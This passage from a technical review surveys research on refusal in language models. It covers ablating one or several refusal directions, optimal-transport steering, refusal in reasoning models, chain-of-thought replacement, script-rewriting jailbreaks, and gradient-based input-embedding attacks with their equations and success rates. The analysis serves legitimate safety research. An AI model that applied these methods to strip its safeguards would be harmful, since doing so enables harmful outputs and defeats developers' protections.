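Two directions at right angles can still depend on each other. For example, if a later layer reads the first number in the stream and writes part of it into the second, ablating the first also reduces the second. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore introduced a stricter criterion, representational independence, which two directions meet if intervening on either one leaves the other unaffected, including in later layers. They found several refusal directions that also met this criterion.

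This is good evidence that the difference in means is not the only vector that works. It is weaker evidence about how the model normally represents refusal, because training can find a vector that has the desired effect even if the model doesn't normally use it. The training targets are also a concern, because the team produced them using the difference in means, ablating it to get example answers to harmful requests and adding it to get example refusals of harmless ones. The new vectors therefore learned to reproduce its effects.

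### Removing several directions at once

Wollschläger and colleagues ablated their directions one at a time. Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025), in *SOM Directions are Better than One*, ablated up to seven together. They argue that refusal may occupy a curved region of activation space, which a single average would describe poorly.

To cover that region, they used a self-organising map, a grid of points that gradually spreads out over a set of data. Each step draws one harmful prompt's activation $x$ at random and moves every point $w_j$ some way towards it:

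$$w_j \leftarrow w_j + \alpha\,\theta_j\,(x - w_j)$$

The step size is $\alpha$. The factor $\theta_j$ is largest for the point closest to $x$ and smaller for points further from that point on the grid, so points that are neighbours on the grid end up in neighbouring parts of the data.

Piras and colleagues prove that the point in a one-point map ends up close to the mean of the data. For example, if the values are 2, 4 and 9, and the point starts at 0 with step sizes of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, it moves to 2, then 3, then 5, which is the mean. Subtracting the harmless mean from the map's single point gives the usual refusal direction. With a grid of 16 points, the same subtraction gives 16 directions.

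An automated search then tried different sets of these directions, and a judge model scored the answers. The table shows attack success rates on 159 HarmBench requests for five of the eight models.

| Model | No ablation | One direction | Best set of two to seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0% | 0% | 59.1% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 15.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 38.9% | 96.3% |
| Qwen 7B | 43.4% | 81.1% | 88.1% |
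| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.1% | 78.0% | 96.0% |

The improvement is very large on some models, but the comparison favours the sets. The search tried 128 or 512 combinations and kept the one that scored best on validation requests, whereas there was no such search for the single direction. Using the search to pick the best single direction from the 16 as well would have been fairer. The baseline for Llama-2 7B also looks weak. Arditi and colleagues reported 22.6% for that model with its system prompt, which Piras and colleagues could not reproduce.

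The chosen directions were moderately or strongly aligned with one another and with the difference in means, whereas the basis vectors of a cone are orthogonal by construction. Ablating seven of them in Llama-2 7B reduced the distance between the harmful and harmless means from 8.82 to 2.18, and the average distance of harmful activations from their own mean from 5.85 to 1.25. So ablating the directions also removes much of the variation among harmful requests, and some of that variation may be unrelated to refusal.

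### Matching the whole distribution

Ablation gives every activation the same component along the refusal direction, namely zero. Harmless requests don't look like that, because their components vary. Nanfack, Belilovsky and Dohmatob (2026), in *Efficient Refusal Ablation in LLM through Optimal Transport*, try to give harmful activations both the mean and the spread of harmless ones. Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another while moving the points as little as possible. For two bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions in one dimension, the best map is:

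$$T(x) = \nu + \frac{\sigma_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma_{\text{harmful}}}\,(x - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the harmful mean, $\nu$ is the harmless mean, and each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation. In the previous section's example, the means along the refusal direction were 4.8 and −0.2. Suppose the standard deviations are 2 for harmful requests and 1 for harmless ones.

| Component before | After ablation | After subtracting r | After transport |
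|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 2 | 0.9 |
| 4.8 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 2.8 | 0 | −2.2 | −1.2 |

Ablation removes the spread altogether. Subtraction corrects the mean but leaves the harmful requests too spread out, while transport corrects both the mean and the spread. In more than one dimension, a matrix replaces the ratio of standard deviations, so the map also matches the covariance, which describes how the dimensions vary together. If the two covariances are equal, transport is the same as subtracting the difference in means.

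A few hundred prompts are too few to estimate a covariance in thousands of dimensions. Nanfack and colleagues therefore used principal component analysis to find the few directions along which the activations vary most, and matched the covariance only along those. They intervened at only one or two layers, whereas ablation intervenes at all of them.

On Llama-2 13B, transport at one layer raised attack success from 46.5% to 79.3%. On Qwen2.5 32B, transport at one layer did worse than ablation (45.8% against 57.6%), but transport at two layers reached 75.9%.

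These gains don't show that refusal needs many dimensions. In a separate test on Llama-2 13B, transport with one principal component succeeded on 81.1% of requests, and adding a second raised this only to 82.4%. With ten components, success fell to 76.1% and the model became much worse at predicting ordinary text. For that model, the improvement over ablation seems to come mainly from how transport changes the activations.

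The size of the improvement also depends heavily on the baseline. On Llama-2 7B, Nanfack and colleagues measured 70.7% for a single direction, while Piras and colleagues measured 0%. The main reason is probably that Piras and colleagues kept the system prompt and Nanfack and colleagues left it out. The two studies also used different judge models. The more elaborate method gained about 10 points in one study and 59 in the other, so neither gain is strong evidence by itself about the geometry of refusal.

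### Harmfulness or refusal

The refusal direction is usually computed as the difference in mean activations between harmful requests that the model refuses and harmless requests that it answers. Because the two groups differ in both harmfulness and the model's response, the direction could encode harmfulness, refusal or a mixture of the two.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* separates refusal from harmfulness by using harmless requests that Gemma 2 9B wrongly refuses. The difference between the model's activations on these requests and on harmless requests it answers should reflect refusal without harm. This difference vector has a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the usual refusal direction. If the usual direction encoded only the decision to refuse, the two should be nearly the same.

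The result is less decisive than it looks because the vector for wrongly refused requests is harder to estimate. Separate estimates of it had an average similarity of 0.77 to one another, compared with 0.92 for the usual direction. Comparing only harmful requests also gives a different result. The difference between those the model refuses and those it answers has a similarity of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 with the usual direction. This suggests that the usual direction mixes harmfulness and refusal, although the harmful requests that a model answers may be the milder ones.

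*HARC* also supports a separation, having found jailbreaks that suppressed either the harmfulness signal or the refusal signal and left the other active. *Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, 2026) cites 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues that also found the two signals separable. Ablation may therefore work by removing the harmfulness signal or by preventing the model from acting on it, and a drop in refusals is compatible with either explanation.

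### Refusals for other reasons

Chat models also decline safe requests, for example when a question is incomplete or asks for something a text model can't do. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares 11 categories of refusal. Six concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. The other five include incomplete questions and questions that treat the model as a person. For each category, the team computed a difference in means from 32 prompts that call for a refusal and 32 ordinary ones.

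Directions for different categories typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly orthogonal. Repeated estimates for the same category had similarities of 0.95 or more, so noise alone does not explain the differences between categories. Safety categories formed one cluster, while incomplete questions and requests beyond the model's abilities formed another.

The similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 may exaggerate how much the categories have in common. Ten of the 11 directions used the same pool of ordinary prompts, so they all subtract nearly the same vector. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ have equal length and are all at right angles, then $a - c$ and $b - c$ have a cosine similarity of exactly 0.5, even though the similarity between $a$ and $b$ is 0.

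Adding almost any of the 11 directions at a high enough strength made the models refuse nearly every request, harmful or harmless. The directions differed in the kind of refusal they produced. In Gemma 2 9B, the direction for incomplete questions mostly produced replies saying the request was unclear, and the direction for questions that treat the model as a person produced replies about the limits of an AI. In Qwen 7B, most directions led to refusals on safety grounds. Differences in effectiveness are hard to see when all refusal rates are close to 100%, so this is only moderate evidence that the directions are interchangeable.

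Ablation gave a less uniform result. On Gemma 2 9B, no direction from a single category reversed more than 14.1% of refusals in a mixed test set. A direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories reversed 81.1% on Gemma 2 9B, 69.5% on Llama-3 8B and 87.1% on Qwen 7B. A single direction can therefore be quite general if the prompts used to compute it are varied enough. The exact figures should be treated with some caution, because the paper also reports that ablating the safety direction sharply reduced refusals on two safety datasets, which is hard to reconcile with that direction's low score on the mixed set.

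Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, avoided the shared pool by giving each type of refusal its own matched pairs of prompts. For missing knowledge, one prompt might ask who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and the other who wrote a novel that does not exist. For ambiguity, one prompt asks when the 2006 film *Casino Royale* came out, and the other leaves out the year. Each safety pair contained a harmful and a harmless instruction with the same sentence structure.

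In Qwen3-4B, the three resulting directions had cosine similarities of 0.09 to 0.19. These are small but probably not accidental, since two random directions in a space of 2,560 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Subtracting one direction could also change the behaviour associated with another. After the safety direction was subtracted, the model invented an actress for a nonexistent film character, though it had previously been unsure. Subtracting the ambiguity direction hardly affected safety refusals.

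Matched pairs also gave stronger directions than unrelated sets of prompts for all three types of refusal. This suggests that differences in topic and style contaminate the usual difference in means. However, the test prompts came from the same templates as the matched pairs, which may have given the matched-pair directions an advantage.

### How many dimensions control requires

Wang and colleagues define the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of dimensions that reliably controls it. Each added dimension should strengthen control up to that number and make little difference beyond it. They count an intervention as successful only if it changes the behaviour and leaves the answer coherent. They tested subspaces with one, two, three and five dimensions on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B.

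For safety refusals, one dimension was enough on both models. Adding the direction caused refusals of harmless requests, ablating it stopped refusals of harmful ones, and extra dimensions had little effect. More than one method of choosing the direction worked, which is consistent with Wollschläger and colleagues' view that the effective vector isn't unique. Principal component analysis worked on Qwen but not on Llama. It subtracts the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts before computing directions, so it may have removed the most useful part.

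The team also studied refusals unrelated to safety by telling the models to refuse every request, including harmless ones such as explaining the difference between nuclear fission and fusion. The safety direction did little to stop these refusals. Five dimensions computed from general refusals did not control them either. Ablating those dimensions had little effect on Llama and made Qwen's answers incoherent.

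This result may be due more to how the team found the dimensions than to the nature of general refusal. For safety, they compared harmful and harmless prompts before the model had replied. For general refusal, they compared finished replies that refused with finished replies that helped. An activation at the end of a refusal could encode that the model has just refused, which may differ from what makes it start refusing. The experiment shows that these five dimensions are not enough, but it doesn't establish that general refusal needs more than five.

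The results also complicate the explanation for Llama-2's resistance to ablation. Llama-2 kept refusing after ablation when its system prompt included an instruction to avoid harmful content. In the two newer models, ablating the safety direction still worked when the prompt included an instruction to refuse harmful requests, and lost most of its effect only with an instruction to refuse everything. Edited models therefore seem to differ in how well they can follow a safety instruction.

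### Transfer between languages and scripts

If the refusal direction encodes something general, a direction computed in one language should work in another. Bin Safi tested this with English, Arabic and Hindi. In Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B, the directions from the three languages had cosine similarities of 0.81 to 0.98. Ablating one language's direction reversed 33% to 92% of refusals in another language. Ablating a random direction reversed none, so the effect does not come from ablation alone.

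Changing how a request is written disrupted refusal more. Bin Safi rewrote 200 harmful requests in Arabizi (Arabic in Latin letters), Hindi in a fixed Latin spelling system, and Leetspeak (English with digits in place of some letters). Refusals fell sharply. For example, Llama-3.1-8B refused 91% of the requests in Arabic script but 11.5% in Arabizi.

Most of the replies that lacked a refusal were not successful jailbreaks. Averaged over ten models, 64.2% of replies to Arabizi requests were off topic, and only 1.0% of all 12,000 replies in the study contained specific harmful content. The models could often work out the meaning of a request when asked to. Qwen3-4B picked the correct meaning of an Arabizi request from four similar options 78.5% of the time, yet refused only 5% of the requests. Asking a model to convert the request back to its normal script before answering raised the refusal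 rate in 11 of 15 combinations of model and rewriting.

Bin Safi tested whether the remaining refusals used the ordinary refusal direction by computing that direction from normally written prompts, then ablating it while each model responded to only the rewritten requests it had refused.

| Model | Rewriting | Refused requests tested | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Arabizi | 17 | 100% |
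| Gemma 3 1B | Arabizi | 29 | 72% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Arabizi | 38 | 45% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Leetspeak | 41 | 29% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | Leetspeak | 46 | 0% |

A random direction reversed no refusals in any of these tests. Bin Safi concludes that the ordinary direction works when a model understands little of the rewritten text and that another mechanism takes over when it understands the text well.

The evidence for this division is thin. Gemma 3 27B answered or refused 88% of the Arabizi requests, so it evidently understood most of them, and its result falls between the extremes. Llama-3.2 3B is also a poor test case, because ablating the English direction reversed only 22% to 30% of its refusals even in normal English. The clearest result is from Gemma 2 9B, where ablation reversed all 17 refusals in Arabizi but only 12 of 41 in Leetspeak, so the direction can lose much of its effect when only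 the spelling changes.

In another experiment, Bin Safi copied the last position's activation from a run on a normally written request into a run on a rewritten one. An activation from an unrelated harmful request restored refusal about as well as one from the same request. So refusal seems to depend on a fairly general signal at that position, with little information about the particular request.

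### The circuits through which steering acts

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) suggest why quite different vectors have similar effects. They traced what happens inside a model after someone adds or subtracts a refusal vector. In this kind of research, a circuit is a set of connections between a model's components that is enough to produce a behaviour. Each connection carries one component's output to another's input.

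The team ran each model with and without the vector and estimated how much each connection contributed to the change in the next token. To test a circuit, they kept the vector's effect on the circuit's connections and reset all others to their normal values. In Gemma 2 2B, Llama-3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B, about a tenth of the connections reproduced 85% of the vector's effect on the output scores.

For the two smaller models, they then compared three refusal vectors, one computed as a difference in means and two trained on example replies with different objectives. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits were nearly the same. When two circuits were compared, at least about 90% of the smaller one's connections also appeared in the larger. A circuit found with one vector also worked for the others, while a random circuit twice as large recovered less than a tenth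 of the effect.

The steering vectors acted mainly by changing the information that attention heads pass on. When Cheng and colleagues held the attention weights at their normal level, steering lost only 8.83% of its effect on average. Doing the same with the values, the transformed vectors that those weights combine, reduced the effect by 64%. Adversarial suffixes instead succeed largely by drawing attention away from the harmful instruction.

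The toy model at the start of this section behaves similarly, because its later layers respond only to the sum of the first two numbers. The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have a cosine similarity of 0, but both change that sum, so both control refusal. A whole cone of vectors would control refusal for the same reason.

The two sides mostly don't conflict. Wang and colleagues show that one direction is often enough to control safety refusals, and Wollschläger and colleagues show that others also work. Neither result establishes how many dimensions the model itself uses. The circuit evidence makes a shared mechanism plausible, but Cheng and colleagues applied all their vectors at the same layer of a model and for the same purpose, so some overlap was to be expected.

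The findings conflict if "a single direction" means one vector that stops refusals in every model and setting. The results for Leetspeak and for instructions to refuse everything count against that claim. For ordinary safety refusals, a more direct test would be to ablate the difference in means throughout a run while adding other directions from a cone. If the added directions all act through the ablated one, the model should keep complying. If it starts refusing again, at least one of them causes refusal without acting through the ablated direction.

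## Refusal in models that reason before answering

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, between special markers before it answers. Whether an ordinary chat model refuses is settled as its reply begins, but in a reasoning model this can be settled before the chain of thought, partway through it, or when the answer starts.

The chain of thought can also lead to a refusal, because every token the model writes becomes part of its input. For example, a model trained to refuse geography questions might respond to one about the capital of Canada by first writing that this is a geography question and that it should decline. When the answer begins, attention heads draw on those sentences as well as the question, so a refusal is the likely continuation. Removing the refusal direction at that point leaves the sentences in the context, where they can still lead to a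 refusal through some other mechanism. Removing the direction from the start of the reasoning onward may prevent the model from writing them.

### How much the written reasoning decides

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* tested this on four open-weight models. Two are small Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on about 800,000 samples from its much larger model R1, a process called distillation. The third, Qwen3-8B, also learned to reason by distillation. The fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, learned through reinforcement learning, and OpenAI trained it to reason about written safety policies in its chain of thought.

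The team gave each model 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts. For each prompt, the model wrote five chains of thought and five answers following each one. The team scored the answers with StrongREJECT, where 0 means a refusal. If the reasoning had no influence, answers that follow the same chain of thought should vary about as much as all answers to the same prompt. The table gives the average standard deviation of the scores.

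| Model | Same prompt | Same prompt and chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

The variation fell in every model, almost to zero in GPT-OSS-20B. Some of the fall is an artefact of comparing groups of 25 answers with groups of five. If one answer in 25 complied by chance, the standard deviation would be 0.196 across all 25, but the standard deviations within the five groups would average only 0.08.

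Individual prompts give better evidence. Some prompts drew both refusals and compliant answers, yet answers that followed the same chain of thought nearly always agreed. If refusal and compliance were equally likely and the reasoning had no influence, the chance of complete agreement within all five groups of answers that shared a chain of thought would be about one in a million. The team found at least 32 such prompts for each model it examined further.

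To find where these decisions form, the team cut chains of thought off after each sentence and had the model finish each shortened chain ten times. In the DeepSeek Llama model, the outcome was often fixed after the first sentence. For one prompt, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 attempts. The same two sentences gave similar scores in the DeepSeek Qwen model (1.00 and 0.13), perhaps because both models learned from R1. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became fixed more gradually.

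These prompts were chosen because the reasoning decided their outcome, so they don't show how often that happens. Still, *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) also suggests that the opening matters. Inserting safety-related tokens in just the first few reasoning steps sharply reduced attack success in all the models tested.

### Ablating a direction in four reasoning models

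*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* then looked for refusal directions. It sorted harmful and borderline prompts by whether the model consistently refused or answered them, and computed two differences in means. One used the template tokens between the prompt and the chain of thought. The other used the average over all tokens in the chain of thought, comparing chains that always led to refusal with chains that always led to compliance. The two vectors generally had low cosine similarity.

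They ablated each vector at every layer and token position. GPT-OSS-20B is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer contains many alternative MLPs, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. They removed the same vector from every expert's output matrix in this model.

The next table gives average StrongREJECT scores on 24 test prompts that all four models had refused before ablation, with scores below 0.4. The team counted unfinished attempts as 0.

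| Model | Prompt-end direction ablated | Reasoning direction ablated |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.294 | 0.888 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.819 | 0.713 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.604 | 0.498 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.562 | 0.519 |

Ablation raised compliance in every model, but neither direction was best for all of them. The results look stronger on the full set of 487 test prompts, where GPT-OSS-20B refused 93.4% before ablation, 7.0% with the prompt-end direction ablated and 3.5% with the reasoning direction ablated. However, this measure counts any average score of at least 0.4 as compliance, so it can include prompts that the model still refuses half the time. The team also used part of the test set to choose the layer for each vector, which probably makes ablation look slightly more effective than it is in all these results.

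GPT-OSS-20B's average with the prompt-end direction is low because the model never finished its chain of thought in 39.9% of attempts, and some chains turned into loops or gibberish. The attempts that did finish must have averaged about 0.94, so the vector removed refusal very effectively when it didn't stop the model from finishing its reasoning.

Ablation also made the models worse at harmless tasks. The team ablated the reasoning direction and tested each model on three benchmarks, covering mathematics, science and general reasoning. Scores fell in 10 of the 12 comparisons, typically by 5% to 30% of the original score. The paper suggests that the refusal direction is partly entangled with general ability.

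The way the team computed the vector may explain some of this. A chain of thought that ends in a refusal differs in many ways from one that works out an answer, including length and amount of planning. A difference in means over all the tokens could therefore include features the model needs for reasoning. Ablation would then remove them at every step, and an early mistake can carry through to the answer. The team didn't test this explanation or run the benchmarks with the prompt-end direction. They also didn't run them on ordinary chat models, so the finding that refusal separates less cleanly in reasoning models depends on a comparison with earlier work that used different tests.

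### Separating the text from the activations

Ablating a direction throughout a run changes both the model's activations and the text it writes. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects in the DeepSeek Llama model. They computed the difference in mean activations between 100 harmful requests that the model refused and 100 harmless ones, at the last template token before the chain of thought. They steered the model away from refusal by subtracting a multiple of this vector at one layer and every token position. They tested this on 100 other harmful requests, all of which the model refused without steering.

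| Chain of thought | Steering during the answer | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0% |
| Original | Yes | 39% |
| Removed | Yes | 70% |
| Rewritten under steering | Yes | 94% |
| Rewritten under steering | No | 48% |

When the original chain of thought is kept, steering can affect only the answer, so the 39% figure measures how well the vector works against reasoning that led to a refusal. A vector computed at the end of the chain of thought did little better, at 43%. Both figures are from the layer where steering worked best.

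Removing the chain of thought raised compliance from 39% to 70%, which suggests that the original text had been counteracting the vector. The team didn't report how often the model complies with no chain of thought and no steering, so some of the increase might come from making a reasoning model skip its reasoning.

When the model could rewrite its chain of thought under steering, the vector influenced both the text and the answer, and compliance reached 94%. Yang and colleagues then isolated the effect of the text by giving the rewritten chain of thought to the model without steering. Compliance in this condition was 48%.

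Yang and colleagues conclude that the activations and the chain of thought jointly maintain refusal. If the two were fully redundant, either would be enough to preserve a refusal, and changing only one would never produce compliance. But steering the answer alone worked on 39 requests, and replacing the text alone worked on 48. If these requests are all among the 94 that the model complied with when both were changed, between 7 and 46 requests needed both changes. The range is wide because the paper doesn't report how far the 39 and the 48 overlap. Redundancy is therefore partial and varies between requests.

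On 50 answers that the team labelled by hand, the judge model classified 4 of 25 refusals as compliance and 3 of 25 compliant answers as refusals. Errors of that size could shift the individual rates, but they are unlikely to explain the gap between 39% and 94%. The larger limitation is that all the results come from one distilled model.

### When reasoning weakens refusal

In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from a model's activations whether it would refuse. In several poorly aligned reasoning models, the predicted probability of refusal stayed high for most of the chain of thought, then dropped sharply at the last tokens before the answer. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop.

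Like the usual refusal direction, the probe may partly detect harmfulness. Yin and colleagues found more direct evidence that something suppresses refusal at that point. They identified attention heads that pushed the activations away from refusal, and disabling about 3% of heads reduced attack success to below 10%.

Yin and colleagues also found that cutting the chain of thought short made models refuse more often. This seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding that removing the chain of thought increased compliance, but the two teams used different requests. Yang and colleagues selected requests that the model had refused after reasoning, while Yin and colleagues studied models that complied with many harmful requests after reasoning. On JailbreakBench, Yin and colleagues measured 32% attack success for the DeepSeek Llama model with no intervention, but Yang and colleagues reported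 0% for that model on 100 requests from the same benchmark. Different judges or sampling settings may explain the gap.

The length of the chain of thought may matter as well as its content. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that the component along the refusal direction shrinks as the chain of thought gets longer, and it reports a similar pattern in GPT-OSS-20B.

### Conflicting results on GPT-OSS-20B

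Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found no single direction that cleanly removed refusal from GPT-OSS-20B. Ablating a direction taken from the end of the prompt reversed 4% of refusals, and ablating one taken from the last token of the chain of thought reversed none. Ablating a direction averaged over the chain of thought stopped 88% of refusals, but only by making the output incoherent.

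*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* reported almost the opposite pattern. The prompt-end direction was highly effective but left many attempts unfinished, while the reasoning direction left only 4.1% unfinished. The studies computed their directions from different prompts and may also have used ablations of different strengths. Reblitz-Richardson edited the matrices of a single layer in three other models, and a similar edit to GPT-OSS-20B would be much weaker than ablation at every layer. Because the results are so sensitive to the method, it remains unclear whether one vector can remove the model's refusals without damaging the model.

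The evidence that written reasoning affects this model's refusals is more consistent. When Reblitz-Richardson started the chain of thought with an argument that the request was acceptable, the model complied with 6 of 10 requests it normally refused, and with 5 of 10 in a repeat. Starting it with an argument that the request was harmful made the model refuse all 7 harmless requests tested. The samples are very small, but the inserted arguments both reduced and increased refusals.

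### Whether a second carrier makes attacks harder

Yang and colleagues achieved the 94% compliance with one fixed vector. The same vector reached only 39% when the original chain of thought stayed in place, but someone who holds the weights can steer the model from the beginning and let it write new reasoning. For this model, the second carrier therefore mainly protects against interventions that begin after the chain of thought is complete.

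Steering can reduce refusals without acting directly on the chain of thought. *TrustMI* (2026) steered Qwen3.5-9B on the user's turn, using a vector for how much the model trusts its user. With reasoning on, the model wrote its chain of thought without steering, yet stronger steering still reduced refusals of harmful tasks. Reasoning did seem to protect performance on harmless tasks, where steering in the opposite direction lowered the score by 14.6 points without reasoning and by 5.0 points with it.

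The chain of thought creates another way to attack. Anyone who runs the model can replace its reasoning without editing the activations, and in the DeepSeek Llama model this alone reversed nearly half the refusals.

Training can make refusal depend less on the text of the reasoning. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) trained models to have the same activations just before the chain of thought whether a harmful request was plain or disguised. The trained models tended to refuse disguised requests even when the researchers replaced the models' reasoning with a compliant chain of thought from the original model. But the training changed the activations in a roughly linear way. In Qwen3-8B, subtracting a single direction at later layers made the trained model comply with most of the disguised requests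 again.

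## Attacks on the input embeddings

An embedding attack changes the vectors that enter a network's first layer and leaves the network itself unchanged. An optimiser adjusts these vectors until the model is likely to begin its reply with a chosen phrase, without needing a direction computed from average activations. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) outlined the idea for chat models and raised the question of whether anyone could protect an open-weight model against it.

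### Why vectors are easier to optimise than words

The optimiser minimises a loss that falls as the chosen opening becomes more likely. Because the loss changes smoothly with the input vectors, one backward pass through the network gives the gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises as each number in the input increases. The optimiser can then move all of these numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, compute a new gradient and repeat.

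An attacker who edits the text of a prompt can't change its embeddings by small amounts. Replacing "capital" with "city" moves the input from one point in the embedding space to another, and the gradient at the first point may be a poor guide to the loss at the second. GCG, the adversarial suffix attack, therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens, and must then run the model on many candidates to find which ones lower the loss.

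Embedding attacks can be far faster than text attacks. In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) measured about 5 seconds per request for an embedding attack and 1,731 seconds for a set of six text attacks on the same type of GPU. The comparison favours the embedding attack because the text attacks together tried 727 prompts for each request.

### The objective and the update

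The attacker first chooses an opening for the reply. For a harmless question about Canada, it might be "The capital is". The loss is the cross-entropy of that opening:

$$\mathcal{L}(v) = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p\big(y_j \mid e, v, y_{<j}\big)$$

Here $e$ stands for the embeddings of the request, $v$ for the vectors the attack optimises, and $y_1, \dots, y_m$ for the tokens of the opening. $p$ is the probability the model gives each token after the input and the earlier tokens of the opening, $y_{<j}$. If the three tokens of an opening have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, their product is 0.36 and the loss is −log 0.36, or about 1.02. The loss would be 0 if the model were certain to write the opening.

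The model's weights stay fixed, and only $v$ changes:

$$v^{(t+1)} = v^{(t)} - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_v \mathcal{L}(v^{(t)})\big)$$

Here $t$ is the step number, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\nabla_v \mathcal{L}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $v$. The sign function replaces each positive number in the gradient with 1 and each negative number with −1, so every coordinate moves by $\alpha$, however small its gradient. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) tried five optimisation methods in *Soft Prompt Threats* and found this one the most stable.

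Suppose a token's embedding is (1, 0), the gradient is (0.4, −0.2) and the step size is 0.1. The gradient's signs are 1 and −1, so the new vector is (1 − 0.1, 0 + 0.1) = (0.9, 0.1). If the only other token in the vocabulary has the embedding (0, 1), the new vector is 0.14 away from the original token and 1.27 away from the other one. Software that converted the new vector back to text would show the original word, even though the model received a different input.

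A single step in the example lowers the loss by roughly 0.1 × (0.4 + 0.2) = 0.06. In general, the reduction is about $\alpha$ times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Each embedding in Llama-2 7B has 4,096 numbers, so a 20-token input contributes 81,920 terms to that sum, and many tiny changes can have a large combined effect.

Repeating the step makes the attack much more successful. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) compared one step with ten on HarmBench requests, with a limit on how far the vectors could move. The success rate rose from 12.6% to 35.6% on Qwen3-4B, from 24.5% to 72.1% on Qwen2.5-3B and from 18.6% to 49.3% on Llama-2 7B.

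Embedding attacks are much stronger when there is no limit on how they can change the vectors. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), a study of defences, reports that unrestricted attacks essentially always succeeded against every defence tested. The successful vectors had almost the same length and direction as the originals, so a cap on distance would hardly have weakened the attack. To compare the defences, the team had to restrict the attack to some of the numbers in each vector, for example 112 of the 3,584 in Gemma 2 9B.

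### Which vectors to change

The same loss and update work with several choices of $v$.

| Variant | What the attack optimises | What the result works for |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Extra vectors after the request | One request |
| Universal | Extra vectors after the request | Many requests, including new ones |
| In place | The request's own embeddings | One request |
| Whole input | Every input vector, without a written request | One chosen output |

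Extra vectors leave the embeddings of the question intact, so the model still receives the original wording. For a universal attack, the optimiser minimises the average loss over $N$ requests:

$$\min_{v} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}_i(v)$$

Each $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the loss for one request and its own target opening. The attacker optimises the vectors once and can then append them to requests outside the training set.

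In-place changes risk altering the question itself. Schwinn and colleagues avoided them because they expected the optimiser to overfit, producing the chosen opening at the expense of the text that followed. *Continuous Embedding Attacks via Clipped Inputs in Jailbreaking Large Language Models* (2024) found this problem when optimising the whole input, as long optimisation often led to repetitive output. In one setting, clipping the input vectors raised the success rate from 62% to 83%.

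### The first systematic tests

Schwinn and colleagues tested individual and universal attacks on 520 harmful requests, using 1, 5 or 20 extra vectors. Of the four 7-billion-parameter models they attacked, only Llama-2 was a difficult target. Vicuna is easy to jailbreak, the Mistral model was a base model without safety training, and Llama Guard is a classifier rather than a chat assistant. They counted an answer as a success if it contained no phrases from a list of stock refusals.

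| Attack on Llama-2 7B | 1 vector | 5 vectors | 20 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual, first affirmative answer | 53.8% | 58.8% | 68.5% |
| Individual, any answer during optimisation | 89.4% | 96.7% | 100% |
| Universal, final vectors, training requests | 79.4% | 88.5% | 95.6% |
| Universal, final vectors, held-out requests | 89.7% | 89.0% | 66.9% |

For the first row, the team scored the answer produced when the attack first triggered the target opening. For the second, they collected answers throughout the optimisation and counted a request as broken if any of them passed. This explains the rise from 68.5% to 100% with 20 vectors. The team checked up to 20 answers per request, and if each had an independent 20% chance of passing, about 99% of requests would count as broken. The higher figure therefore reflects what a persistent attacker might get, and is little guide to how reliably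 a single attempt works.

For the last row, the team optimised the vectors on a quarter of the requests and tested them on the rest. A single vector succeeded on 89.7% of the held-out requests, which is strong evidence that the attack can suppress refusal in general, without being tailored to each request. Adding more vectors lowered the held-out success rate. Vectors from the end of the optimisation also did worse than earlier ones, which again suggests overfitting.

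The team then compared the universal attack with fine-tuning Llama-2 to remove its safeguards. Fifty steps of fine-tuning gave a success rate of 88.8% on the held-out requests. The embedding attack reached the same rate after 30 steps and 93.6% after 90, and used a quarter of the memory. It needed only the target openings, not examples of harmful answers. But the two methods used different training data, and a longer fine-tuning run might have closed the gap.

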